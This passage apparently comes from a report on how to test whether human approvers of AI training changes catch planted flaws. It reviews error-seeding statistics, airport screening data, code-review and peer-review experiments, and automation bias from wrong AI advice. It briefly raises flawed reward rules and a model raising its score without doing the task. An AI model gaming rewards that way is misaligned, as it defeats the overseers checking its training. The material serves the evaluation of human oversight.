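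Small counts make the estimate unstable. The interval for the catch rate runs from 59% to 87%, so the estimated number of flaws that got through ranges from about 10 down to about 2. That range doesn't account for chance variation in how many real flaws the approvers find. The Air Force report gives an example with 80 real errors and 20 planted ones. If a programmer finds 25 errors and 6 of them are planted, the estimate is 63 real errors. If only 4 are planted, the estimate is 105.

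A more serious problem is that the estimate assumes planted and real flaws are equally easy to find, and it changes a great deal if they are not.

| If approvers catch this share of real flaws | The 15 they found imply a total of | Flaws that got through |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 17 | 2 |
| 75%, the same as planted flaws | 20 | 5 |
| 50% | 30 | 15 |
| 25% | 60 | 45 |

The test results don't show which row is correct. According to the Air Force report, when some errors are inherently hard to find, the method tends to estimate only the number of easier ones. Testers who plant obvious flaws will make the same mistake, and their estimate of the remaining flaws will be lowest when they understand the real ones least.

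*An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique* tested the assumption that planted and real errors are about equally hard to find overall. The researchers planted errors in 17 independently written programs that did the same job, making 408 versions with one planted error each, and measured how long each program ran on average before it failed. Both planted and real errors ranged from easy to very hard to find, which the researchers took as support for the assumption. But errors of the same type were not equally hard to find, and a planted error occasionally corrected a real one. The study measured failures of running programs, so it does not show whether a person reading a proposal would find planted and real flaws equally easily.

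Testers can reduce the problem by making a separate estimate for each grade of difficulty, as the Air Force report suggests. Suppose approvers catch 18 of 20 easy planted flaws and 12 of 20 hard ones, and that 12 of the 15 real flaws they find are hard. Testers would then estimate that there were about 3 easy real flaws and 20 hard ones in total, so approvers missed about 8. Pooling the two grades would give an estimate of only 5 missed. However, splitting the data makes the counts even smaller, and testers can't make an estimate for a grade in which approvers catch none of the planted flaws.

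### How many flaws it takes to score one person

If ten approvers share the 40 flaws equally, each sees only four, as in the earlier example of five approvers and 20 flaws. One miss then lowers a person's score by 25 percentage points.

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) examines how many planted items are needed to distinguish people by their detection performance. The study analyzed 1,199,838 events in which a screener was shown an image containing an artificial threat. The data came from 728 screeners at a European airport between July 2015 and June 2019. The software added a threat to the images of 2.9% of bags.

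The researchers estimated reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between screeners. If reliability is 0.7, lasting differences account for 70% of the variation and chance for the other 30%. They randomly split each screener's events into two equal sets and checked whether screeners with high hit rates in one set also had high hit rates in the other. They repeated the split 10,000 times and averaged the results.

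Reliability rises with the number of items, and the Spearman–Brown formula predicts by how much. If a test has reliability r₁, a test *k* times as long has reliability:

r₂ = k × r₁ ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × r₁]

The prediction closely matched the airport's data. Textbooks recommend a reliability of at least 0.7 for a first impression or for comparing groups, and at least 0.8, ideally above 0.9, if the score has consequences for the person.

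| Reliability | TIP events needed per screener in six months, average | Range over eight half-years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 125 | 93 to 189 |
| 0.8 | 214 | 159 to 324 |
| 0.9 | 481 | 357 to 728 |

The numbers rose because of a ceiling effect. By the last three half-years, the average hit rate had reached at least 90%. Most screeners had close to a perfect score, so the differences between them were small compared with chance variation. In the final half-year, no screener saw the 728 images needed for a reliability of 0.9. Buser and colleagues could not tell whether screeners had become more skilled or had learned to recognize the images. They advise airports to replace the easiest images when the average hit rate approaches 90%.

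Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) found the same pattern in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*. Among 333 screeners of cabin bags, most of whom caught nearly everything, the correlation between hit rates on odd and even days was only 0.33 after seven months. Among 74 screeners of checked bags, who saw harder images, it was 0.70 after one month. The checked-bag system also used ready-made pictures of whole bags, so difficulty varied less between showings.

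If approvers differed as much as the airport's screeners did, the Spearman–Brown formula would give a reliability of about 0.07 for scores based on four flaws each. Chance would account for more than nine tenths of the variation in those scores. A reliability of 0.8 would require 214 flaws per approver, or 2,140 for the team, which is more than the number of proposals it reviews in a year. Forty flaws spread over ten approvers are therefore enough to estimate the approval process's overall catch rate (with a wide interval of 59% to 87%), but too few to score individual approvers reliably.

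Approvers might differ from one another more than trained and certified screeners do. If some check every proposal and others check none, fewer flaws would be enough to reveal the difference. Someone who normally catches 75% of flaws has only a 0.4% chance of missing all four in a test, so missing all four would justify a conversation with that approver and a test with a few more flaws. But if ten approvers each catch 75%, the chance that at least one of them misses all four is about 4%.

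A team of skilled approvers can also have low reliability, because reliability falls when people perform alike. A team in which everyone catches 95% of the flaws could have lower reliability than one in which half the members never read the code.

### Whether scores predict performance on real items

A reliable TIP score may still not measure the ability to find real weapons, so Buser and colleagues compared TIP scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests at the same airport. The paper gives the number of screeners tested as 474 in one place and 468 in another. Screeners found the hidden item in 79% of the tests.

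When a screener's TIP hit rate was one standard deviation higher, the odds of passing a covert test were about 1.46 times as high. That would raise a 79% chance of passing to about 85%. The paper gives the odds ratio as 1.481 in the text and 1.463 in the table, but the coefficient of 0.381 matches the table. The analysis controlled for the type of item, the checkpoint, the X-ray machine and the difficulty of the test.

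Test difficulty mattered far more than the screener's score. The odds of finding an item were about one-eighth as high in the hardest covert tests as in the easiest, so a laboratory's catch rate may depend more on its mix of difficulty grades than on its choice of approvers.

TIP hit rates were also higher than covert-test hit rates, so Buser and colleagues warn that a screener who detects 90% of TIP images should not be expected to detect 90% of real threats. TIP scores were useful for comparing screeners and tracking performance over time, but they overestimated how much screeners catch. Catch rates for seeded flaws could also be too high, which would make the error-seeding estimate too low.

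The study covers one airport and has no usable false-alarm rates, because screeners also stop bags for oversized liquids and other legitimate reasons. Some of the relationship between the two tests may therefore reflect differences in how strict screeners are. A screener who stops more bags will find more artificial threats and more real ones without being better at telling them from harmless objects. Hofer and Schwaninger found that cabin screeners' alarm rates on bags without an artificial threat ranged from 0% to 19%, so strictness does vary. Their checked-bag system could measure strictness properly because it showed every bag both with and without a bomb. Control proposals would let a laboratory measure its reviewers' strictness too.

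### When 40 flaws count as fewer

The exact interval treats the 40 results as independent, like 40 coin tosses. They aren't fully independent if the same person reviewed several of the flaws, or if several flaws are of the same type. Statisticians call a group of results that share a reviewer or a flaw type a cluster.

Suppose the 40 flaws consist of ten from each of four classes, and approvers catch 9 leaks of test data, 9 coding errors, 8 misleading summaries and 4 flawed reward rules. The total is still 30, but knowing that a flaw involves a reward rule now helps predict whether approvers will catch it. A standard formula shows how much this matters. The number of results is divided by:

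1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where *m* is the number of flaws in each cluster and ρ is the correlation between results in the same cluster. For results this uneven, ρ is about 0.2, so the 40 flaws carry about as much information as 14 independent ones. The interval for the catch rate widens from 59–87% to roughly 46–93%. With only four classes, even this is a rough estimate.

Clustering by approver usually reduces the effective sample size less when each person sees only a few flaws. If ten approvers reviewed four flaws each, with a correlation of 0.1 between results from the same approver, the 40 flaws would count as about 31 independent ones. If two approvers reviewed 20 each, the flaws would count as about 14.

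The ordinary interval is adequate for a claim about these ten approvers and these four flaw classes in equal proportions. Testers need the wider interval for a claim about other approvers, or about kinds of flaw that nobody planted, because it allows for how much the results vary between people and between classes.

Published studies handle this by treating the cluster as the unit of analysis. Buser and colleagues grouped the covert tests by screener. Chen and colleagues had 4,551 judgments but only 19 tasks, so they grouped the judgments by task. They also repeated the analysis 19 times, leaving out a different task each time, and the result never changed much.

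A laboratory can do the same with its classes of flaw. Excluding the reward rules, the approvers in the example caught 26 of 30 flaws, or 87%. Excluding the leaks, they caught 21 of 30, or 70%. That gap is another reason to report each class separately. Testers should also assign flaws to approvers at random within each class. If one approver received all the reward rules, nobody could tell whether a low score came from the approver or the flaws.

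## How many planted errors reviewers catch in code and research papers

An approver has to read a training change partly as code and partly as research. Researchers have planted errors in both kinds of work to see what reviewers find. Reviewers usually caught about half of the errors or fewer, unless someone told them what to look for. In most of these experiments, each person worked alone on unfamiliar material, and nobody was harmed if an error got through.

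### Reviewing code without a warning

In *First Come First Served* (2022), Fregnan and colleagues asked 106 people, 72 of them software developers, to review a change to shopping code as they normally would, without telling them it contained two planted bugs. One bug denied certain customers a 10% discount that the documentation promised them. The other was a missing instruction, which made the program add a second surcharge to orders shipped to the United Kingdom. A bug counted as found only if the reviewer left a comment near it that clearly described it, much like the right-reason rule for seeded flaws.

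Of the reviewers, 52 (49%) caught the discount bug, 50 (47%) caught the shipping bug, and 30 caught neither. Reviewers who caught one bug were only slightly more likely to catch the other. Half of those who caught the discount bug also caught the shipping bug, compared with 44% of those who missed the discount bug. Testing each person with two flaws would therefore have revealed little about who was a good reviewer.

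In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), Braz, Fregnan and colleagues planted a security flaw in about 140 lines of code for managing employees' vacations. They gave 80 reviewers a version open to SQL injection, a well-known attack in which someone types database commands into a field meant for ordinary data. The other 66 reviewers received a version that accepted a number without checking its range, so a user could gain by entering a negative number.

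Both flaws come from failing to check what users enter, but 65% of reviewers caught the SQL injection and only 21% caught the unchecked number. Textbooks teach people to recognize SQL injection, whereas reviewers had to work out for themselves how an attacker could exploit the unchecked number. An approver also has to work out for themselves how the earlier proposal to ignore unfinished tests could do harm.

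These rates exclude many people who might have done worse. Of the 372 people who opened the shopping experiment, Fregnan and colleagues kept only those who completed every step, then removed those who had left no comments and spent less than ten minutes. This is reasonable for studying how people review, but a laboratory that dropped its least careful approvers would hide the careless approval it was trying to detect. However, the volunteers' only reward was a $5 donation to charity, and approvers responsible for a real model may try harder.

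### Warnings, instructions and checklists

After the first review, Braz and colleagues told everyone that the vacation code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and invited those who had missed it to look again. Another 13 people found the SQL injection and 7 found the unchecked number, which raised the totals to 81% and 32%. There was no comparison group, so some of them might have succeeded on a second look even without the warning. The code also contained an ordinary bug that 70 people had missed the first time, and nobody reported it in the second review. The warning may have drawn their attention away from it, or they may have thought only security problems counted.

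In a later experiment, *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) gave different reviewers different instructions from the start. The 150 participants reviewed 160 lines of code for registering users on a website. The code contained two planted vulnerabilities. It wrote users' passwords to an error log, and it protected passwords with MD5, an outdated algorithm that attackers can break. Of the 33 reviewers given no special instructions, 1 (3%) caught the logged passwords and 7 (21%) caught the outdated algorithm. Of the 41 told to look for security problems, 46% caught the first and 61% the second.

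Reviewers caught 12% of the vulnerabilities without the instructions and 54% with them, or between four and five times as many. The paper reports that instructed reviewers were eight times more likely to detect a vulnerability, but that figure is a ratio of odds. The effect is still one of the largest in any of these experiments, and the instructions were only a few sentences long.

People who weren't given the instruction and missed the flaws often said they had been thinking about something else, such as readability. Three said that finding the outdated algorithm was not their responsibility, and one assumed that somebody else would assess security. An approver who sees that a proposal has passed its automated checks could easily make the same assumption.

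Giving reviewers a checklist as well as the instruction made little difference. One group had to work through 22 security questions, and another received a shorter list of seven that all applied to the code. Both lists included questions that pointed to the planted vulnerabilities. Both groups caught the logged passwords 46% of the time, the same rate as people who had only the instruction. The group with 22 questions caught the outdated algorithm 57% of the time and the group with seven caught it 68% of the time, compared with 61% for those without a list. Differences of that size could be chance, but with about 40 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit.

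A laboratory could try a similar instruction, asking approvers how a model might raise its score under each proposed change without doing the task. These experiments used well-known security flaws, so the effect on flawed reward functions could be much smaller. A laboratory that adopts the question should include it in every review, because adding it only during a test would alert the approvers and inflate the catch rate.

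Neither experiment measured false alarms on sound code, so reviewers who were looking for security problems may also have objected to more harmless code. An earlier experiment provides some evidence for this concern. Researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. Nobody found all seven, and developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, perhaps because some of them were just more willing to object.

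### Where the flaw is and how much there is to read

Fregnan and colleagues designed the shopping experiment to test whether reviewers pay less attention to files they see later. They randomly put the file with the discount bug either first or last. When it came first, 34 of 56 reviewers (61%) caught the bug, compared with 18 of 50 (36%) when it came last. The shipping bug showed a smaller difference in the same direction, 52% against 43%, which could be due to chance.

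Afterwards, about three quarters of the reviewers said the position of the bugs had not affected them. Approvers in a debriefing may be equally unaware of what made them miss a flaw. Testers should therefore vary where they place seeded flaws and compare the catch rates, rather than rely on what approvers remember. They also need to put the matching part of a control proposal in the same position as the flaw.

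The pattern also appears, more weakly, in ordinary projects. *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) examined 330,343 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 182 open-source projects. Of the files listed first, 56.7% were later involved in a bug fix, compared with 61.5% of those listed thirtieth. Each extra file in a change reduced any given file's odds of receiving a comment by about 8.7%.

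Files in pull requests of around ten files had the lowest rate of later bug fixes. Very small pull requests may have had a higher rate because they gave reviewers too little context. The data come from records of real projects rather than an experiment, so the files that come first alphabetically may differ from the rest in other ways. Also, a file edited in a later bug fix may not have contained the bug when reviewers approved it.

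Splitting a large training change into small ones might therefore make some flaws harder to see. In the leaked-data example, an approver who received the formatting step and the duplicate filter as separate proposals could reasonably approve both. Testers could plant a flaw that spans two proposals to see whether anyone notices it.

### Experience and specialist knowledge

Years of professional experience did not significantly predict who caught the planted bugs in the shopping experiment or either security experiment. Participants who reviewed code more often did better in the 2021 experiment, but not in the 2022 one. Most participants already knew how to program, so the results don't mean that a novice would do as well as an engineer.

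Knowledge of the particular flaw seems to matter more. The only uninstructed reviewer who caught the logged passwords in Braz and colleagues' 2022 experiment worked at a bank that warned its staff about this kind of mistake. Reviewers who missed the outdated algorithm most often cited a lack of knowledge or experience. Some AI reviewers given planted bugs similarly struggled with the conventions of professions they did not know well.

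Seniority is therefore a doubtful basis for deciding who approves which training changes. An engineer who has dealt with test data leaking into training data may be better at spotting another leak than a more senior colleague who has not. Testers could ask approvers beforehand which kinds of flaw they have dealt with in their work, then check whether their answers predict their catches better than their years of experience do. Testers should ask about many kinds of flaw so that the questions do not reveal which ones are in the test.

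### Help from tests and AI reviews

In the early 1980s, Victor Basili and Richard Selby compared reading code with testing it (*Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, 1985). They gave 32 professional programmers and 42 students small programs containing a total of 34 faults, some of them original mistakes and others planted. Participants knew they were looking for faults, and each used three methods on different programs. To read a program, they worked out what each part did, combined the parts into a description of the whole, and compared that with the specification.

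The professionals found more faults by reading than with either method of testing, even though the code had no explanatory comments. One group of students did equally well by reading and by testing against the specification, and the other showed no difference between the methods. Readers also gave the most accurate estimates of the share of faults they had found.

Modern automated tests are far more extensive, so this does not show that reading would still find more faults. But the reading method could suit approvers, who often start from a summary written by the AI agent that proposed the change. An approver could work out from the code what the change does before reading the summary. This would take longer but should make a mismatch between the two easier to notice.

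Approvers may also start from an AI system's review. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) tested how this affects reviewing with 29 developers, who produced 72 reviews of short programs. The researchers had planted 48 problems across 12 programs. Most of the problems, such as duplicated sections, made the code harder to maintain, but some made it give wrong answers. One function used base 8 to produce hexadecimal numbers, which are base 16. The developers started a third of the reviews from scratch and a third from a review by the AI model GPT-4. For the rest, the researchers supplied a review that identified every planted problem and falsely told the developers that an AI had written it.

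Developers caught a median of 50% of the planted problems whether they started from scratch or from GPT-4's review, which had already identified 42% on average. Those given the review kept most of its comments, concentrated on the lines it mentioned, and found few of the planted problems it had missed. They reported more minor problems than those who started from scratch, but saved no time. When the supplied review was complete, they usually reported every planted problem.

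The program under review affected the odds of catching a problem much more than GPT-4's help did. The odds were about one-eighth as high for a pair of text-handling programs as for a pair that drew mazes. The text-handling programs were among the longest, at 426 and 509 lines, which may partly explain the difference.

AI reviewers have improved greatly since GPT-4, and a person who accepts a better list of problems from an AI will report more real ones. The combined catch rate would then rise even if the person can't find anything the AI misses, so testers should score the person and the AI separately, as they would with automated checks.

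Tufano and colleagues suggest showing people the AI's review only after they have submitted their own. A laboratory could record the approver's first and final decisions to show what the person and the AI each contributed. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) evaluates newer AI reviewers but still cites findings like these as a reason not to trust AI-written reviews too much.

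### Reviewing AI-written code

The experiments above did not use changes written by AI agents, and experiments on AI-written code have often measured something other than how many flaws reviewers catch. According to *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026), earlier experiments on AI assistance and security focused on people writing new code. *Helpful or Harmful?* measures how often developers who use AI to repair a vulnerability submit a patch that passes the software tests but leaves the vulnerability in place. It checks each patch with both the tests and a real attack, a method testers could also use to confirm that a seeded flaw does harm. But these developers help produce the patches they judge, so their failure rate is not the miss rate of a separate approver.

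Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, analyzed 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects. Human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on code written by AI agents than on code written by people. They may have checked the agents' code more carefully, or it may have needed more explanation. The figure covers only code that somebody commented on.

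Bodkin and colleagues measured human review comments per thousand lines in leading open-source AI projects, counting only changes that a person had reviewed. Between the first quarter of 2024 and the period from late 2025 to June 2026, the rate fell to 36% of its initial level for AI-assisted changes and to 46% for changes with no detected use of AI.

Reviewers may be working as hard as before but spreading their attention over much more code, which could explain some of this decline. The median regular contributor submitted 183% more code in the second quarter of 2026 than in early 2024. If reviewers wrote 46% as many comments per line on 2.8 times as many lines, they would have written about 1.3 times as many comments in total. This estimate is rough because the two figures cover different sets of changes.

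A simple record of approvals would not show this shift. For code without detected AI use, the share of changes that received at least one formal human review stayed at about 80% throughout. For accounts that submitted very large numbers of changes, usually with automated tools, that share fell below 30%. The group without detected AI use probably includes some AI-assisted code, because some AI use leaves no trace.

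The number of review comments measures reviewers' attention rather than how many flaws they catch. A reviewer can write ten comments about variable names and miss a reversed penalty, or write none because they correctly found nothing wrong. Rahman and colleagues found that files with more review comments were no less likely to be involved in later bug fixes. Difficult files probably get more comments and have more bugs, so this doesn't show that commenting is useless. But if approvers at a laboratory began writing half as many comments, the laboratory would need a seeded-flaw test to learn whether they were also missing more flaws.

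### Planted errors in research papers

The flaw in a research paper is often in the study's design or conclusions, even if every sentence and calculation is correct. Training proposals can have the same kind of flaw, as with the trial run that was too short to show the effect of ignoring unfinished tests.

Medical journals have tested whether reviewers notice planted errors. For *Who Reviews the Reviewers?* (1998), Baxt and colleagues wrote a fictitious paper claiming that the drug propranolol relieved migraine, and put 10 major and 13 minor errors in it. *Annals of Emergency Medicine* sent it to all its reviewers, and 203 returned a review. On average they identified about a third of the major errors, and 68% did not realize that the results failed to support the conclusions.

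The reviewers were better at rejecting the paper than at identifying its errors. Of the 199 who made a recommendation, 117 advised rejection, 67 asked for revisions and only 15 advised acceptance. Those who advised rejection had found 39% of the major errors, while those who advised acceptance had found 17%. A reviewer who has found four of the ten major errors already has grounds to reject the paper, and so has little reason to look for the rest.

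Results from papers with several planted errors are hard to convert into a catch rate for proposals with a single flaw. Suppose a reviewer has a 29% chance of noticing each error, independently of the others. The reviewer then has a 95% chance of finding at least one error in a paper with nine, but only a 29% chance in a paper with one. A laboratory that planted several flaws in each proposal could therefore report that its approvers stopped nearly all the proposals, even if they would usually miss a flaw that appeared alone.

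In *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers and Asking Them to Sign Their Reports*, Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) tested whether reviewers would find more flaws if they signed their reports or did not know the authors' names. They introduced eight weaknesses into a paper that a medical journal had already accepted and sent it to 420 reviewers, of whom 221 responded. The reviewers commented on an average of two weaknesses, and neither signing reports nor hiding the authors' names made a significant difference. Naming the person who approves a decision therefore may not make them better at finding flaws, although signing a review carries less responsibility than approving a training run.

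Training reviewers had a small and temporary effect. For *What Errors Do Peer Reviewers Detect, and Does Training Improve Their Ability to Detect Them?* (2008), Schroter and colleagues sent 607 *BMJ* reviewers three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors. Before training, the reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors (29%). The researchers then randomly assigned them to a face-to-face course, a self-taught package or no training.

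In an earlier report on the same trial, published in 2004, the two trained groups found an average of 3.14 and 2.96 major errors in the next paper, compared with 2.13 in the untrained group. Six months later, the advantage was no longer apparent. Trained reviewers were also more likely to recommend rejection (92% and 84%, compared with 76%). Because every paper contained serious errors, the trial could not show whether training had made reviewers more perceptive or just stricter. A laboratory evaluating a course for approvers would need to include proposals without serious flaws as controls and repeat the test months later.

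Reviewers of papers also tend to notice different things. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, had 45 scientists rate 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and related journals. A second human reviewer raised only about 26% of the points the first had raised. The low overlap suggests a second approver might catch flaws the first missed. A second AI reviewer might add less, because the AI reviewers repeated one another much more often than people did. Kim and colleagues planted no errors, so they could judge whether a criticism was correct but not how many problems every reviewer had missed.

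Approvers may catch errors at different rates from journal reviewers, who are usually unpaid outsiders and cannot rerun the experiment. An approver may be able to inspect the data, ask for another trial or talk to a colleague who ran a similar one. Approvers who never use these options may do no better than the journal reviewers, so testers should record what each approver opened and requested, along with the decision.

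### Comparing the results

The table gives the main catch rates from these experiments. For the papers, it counts only major errors or weaknesses.

| Experiment | Reviewers | Planted errors | Conditions | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *First Come First Served* | 106 volunteers | Discount bug and shipping bug | No warning; file shown first or last | Discount: 61% first, 36% last; shipping: 52% first, 43% last |
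| Braz and colleagues (2021) | 146 volunteers | SQL injection or unchecked number | No warning | 65% and 21% |
| | | | Total after a warning and second look | 81% and 32% |
| Braz and colleagues (2022) | 150 volunteers | Logged passwords and outdated algorithm | No special instructions | 3% and 21% |
| | | | Told to look for security problems | 46% and 61% |
| Tufano and colleagues | 29 developers | 48 problems in 12 programs | With or without GPT-4's review | Median of 50% in both cases |
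| Baxt and colleagues | 203 journal reviewers | 10 major errors in one paper | Journal review | About 34% |
| Godlee and colleagues | 221 journal reviewers | 8 weaknesses in one paper | Signed or unsigned review | About 25% |
| Schroter and colleagues | 607 journal reviewers | 9 major errors per paper | Before training | 29% |

Averaging these percentages would be a mistake because they measure different things. Some give the share of people who caught one particular bug, while others give the share of errors that a typical person found in a paper full of them. None comes with a false-alarm rate from matched work without planted errors. The mix of flaws also affects the result. Including the Linux experiment, in which maintainers rejected or ignored every invalid change, would raise the average even though reviewers would be no better at spotting an unchecked number.

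The researchers also chose how hard the errors were. Both teams led by Braz first tried their vulnerabilities on small groups to see how many people found them, then revised the material based on the results. Piloting helps because a bug that everyone catches or everyone misses cannot show whether instructions make a difference. A catch rate near 50% may therefore partly reflect the choice of a suitable bug, and is no evidence that reviewers stop half of the bugs in ordinary work.

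## How many errors professionals catch when checking radiology reports and AI advice

Radiologists proofread written reports, and many now decide whether to accept or overrule advice from AI systems. Someone approving a training change does similar work when they read an AI agent's account of the change and decide whether to trust it. Researchers have planted errors in both radiology reports and AI advice. The share of errors that proofreaders caught varied widely between experiments, and wrong AI advice usually made professionals' decisions worse.

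### Errors planted in written reports

A radiology report describes what an image shows and ends with a short conclusion, called the impression. In *Large language models for error detection in radiology reports*, Salam, Stüwe and colleagues (2025) started with 120 reports that four radiologists had based on real ones. A trainee radiologist put up to seven errors into each of 100 reports and left the other 20 clean. The errors included misheard words, wrong units and impressions that contradicted the findings. The four radiologists then reviewed the altered reports and kept only the 397 errors they agreed on. Three readers also checked the reports for errors that nobody had planted.

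That last check is worth copying because a report can look correct and still contain an error. Kim, Kim and colleagues (*Large-Scale Validation of the Feasibility of GPT-4 as a Proofreading Tool*, 2025) ran OpenAI's GPT-4 on 10,000 head-scan reports that physicians had judged free of errors. Only 5% of the errors it reported were real, but a report containing one would have been an unfair control.

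Salam and colleagues tested only AI models on their set of reports, which has too many errors and too few clean reports for a seeded-flaw test. Five sixths of the reports were flawed, with a median of four errors each, so human readers would soon expect to find errors. Only 20 reports were clean, and a reader who raised no false alarms on them could still have a false-alarm rate as high as 14%, by the formula that gives the upper limit on a miss rate.

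Roman Gertz and colleagues at University Hospital of Cologne also tested people. They planted 150 errors in 100 of 200 reports, with at most three in each, according to *GPT-4 Matches Radiologists in Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports* (2024), a press release from RSNA, the society that published the study. Six radiologists looked for the errors. Hall (2024) gives their reading times in *Can GPT-4 Improve Accuracy in Radiology Reports?*

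| Readers | Average share of errors caught | Average time per report |
|---|---|---|
| Two senior radiologists | 89.3% | 51.1 seconds |
| Two attending radiologists (fully trained specialists) | 80.0% | 43.2 seconds |
| Two residents (doctors in specialist training) | 80.0% | 66.6 seconds |

One of the senior radiologists caught 142 of the 150 errors, so the other must have caught about 126, or 84%. Each group had only two people, so one exceptional proofreader could account for the apparent benefit of seniority. The residents spent about 50% longer on each report than the attending radiologists but did not catch more errors. GPT-4 caught 82.7%, but much stronger models have since replaced it.

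These readers knew they were in an experiment, unlike the radiologists whose routine work Evans and colleagues seeded with old mammograms. Gertz and colleagues acknowledged that being observed may have raised the catch rates. In Kim and colleagues' experiment with head-scan reports, human readers caught only 33% to 69% of the planted factual errors, although they took 82 to 121 seconds per report. Gertz's and Kim's teams planted different kinds of error, which may explain more of the difference in catch rates than the readers' skill does.

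In an editorial that Hall quotes, the Yale radiology professor Howard Forman asked whether radiologists would still proofread as carefully once an AI had checked a report. Code reviewers who started from an AI's review found few of the problems the AI had missed. Experiments that deliberately supply wrong AI advice test this concern more directly.

### Deliberately wrong advice

Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, asked six radiologists to read the same 90 chest X-rays four times and decide which patients needed a follow-up scan. Half of the patients had lung cancer. The radiologists worked without AI the first time, then with results they believed came from AI programs the other three times. The researchers had written these results themselves and made 12 of them wrong, calling four cancers normal and eight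 healthy patients abnormal. They later excluded one radiologist who doubted the cover story.

Without AI, the other five radiologists missed an estimated 2.7% of the four cancers. When the supposed AI called those cancers normal, they missed between 21% and 33%, depending on how the researchers presented the result. The eight healthy patients were difficult cases even without AI, and the radiologists wanted a follow-up scan for 51% of them. That rose to between 81% and 86% after the wrong result. The same people read the same images each time, so differences in skill or difficulty cannot explain the change. But five people reading four cancers make only 20 decisions in each condition, so the true rates could be quite different.

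In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, a widely quoted experiment by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which served to establish the system's credibility, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion?* Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

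| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was correct | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists saw an AI suggestion for every mammogram, so the table does not show how accurate they would have been without AI. For example, inexperienced radiologists might have rated 60% of the images correctly alone, then gained 20 points from correct suggestions and lost 40 from wrong ones, which would produce the gap in the table. When the suggestion was wrong, the very experienced radiologists did better than the others but still gave the wrong rating more than half the time.

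Experience protected people from AI errors more completely in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, in which nine readers checked brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels). Where the AI had wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called the scan normal in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers called it normal in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI.

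Physicians trained in using AI still scored lower on diagnostic reasoning when some of its recommendations contained errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomized trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group whose recommendations contained no errors, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment.

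If the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, the drop in those cases was about twice the overall drop. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect may have been larger among those who read the advice. All participants had taken the course, so the trial could not show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

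### The same error from a colleague or an AI

People might follow wrong advice from any confident source. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) isolated the effect of believing that the advice came from an AI. The researchers showed each of 1,339 teachers in Greece one student exercise with a wrong grade, and randomly assigned them to be told that either a colleague or an AI system had graded it.

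The exercise had five answers, and the teachers had a list showing which ones were correct. The assigned grade was always 5 out of 10. This was too harsh for teachers who saw work with four correct answers, which deserved an 8, and too lenient for those who saw work with one correct answer, which deserved a 2. The teachers then gave their own grade, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair one.

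When the assigned grade was too harsh, teachers who thought a colleague had assigned it ended up an average of 1.38 points from the fair grade, and those who thought an AI had assigned it ended up 1.58 points away. After adjusting for the teachers' backgrounds, the researchers estimated the difference at 0.30 points (95% interval 0.10 to 0.50). That is 22% of the 1.38-point gap, but it does not mean that 22% fewer teachers corrected the grade. The original error was three points, so both groups removed roughly half of it, and teachers who thought the grade came from an AI left about another tenth in place.

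The label made no detectable difference when the grade was too lenient. But the interval for that result runs from −0.63 to 0.41 points, so an effect as large as the one for harsh grades is still possible.

Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers took harshness as a sign of competence. In their analysis, perceptions of the grader's ability accounted for about 73% of the label's effect. But teachers rated ability after choosing a grade, and on average they rated the AI as less able than the human colleague, which fits the explanation poorly. The label had a clear effect on teachers under 51 and on those who felt confident with technology. The researchers found no clear effect among older or less confident teachers, but they advise caution about comparing the groups because the intervals overlap.

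### Not looking, deferring and not knowing

Someone who lets an error through may never have looked at the evidence, may have looked and then deferred to the AI, or may not have known enough to recognize the error. A smaller caseload might help an approver who never opens the code, but not one who doesn't understand reward functions.

Testing people without the advice helps to rule out lack of knowledge as the reason they miss errors. Bernstein and colleagues' radiologists found nearly all of the four cancers when they worked alone, so they knew how to recognize them. The teachers' list of correct answers served the same purpose, since anyone who read it could work out the fair grade. But the experiment could not show whether the AI label led teachers to skip the list or to read it and keep the low grade anyway.

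*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) reports an eye-tracking study in which ten readers from the British breast screening program examined 60 mammograms, then did so again six weeks later with a commercial AI system. The errors were the system's own, but the researchers chose mammograms on which it made many. Of the cancers that the AI missed, the median reader caught 71% without the AI and 39% with it. Readers' eyes settled on points in the images of these cancers only slightly less often with the AI, 0.44 times per second instead of 0.47.

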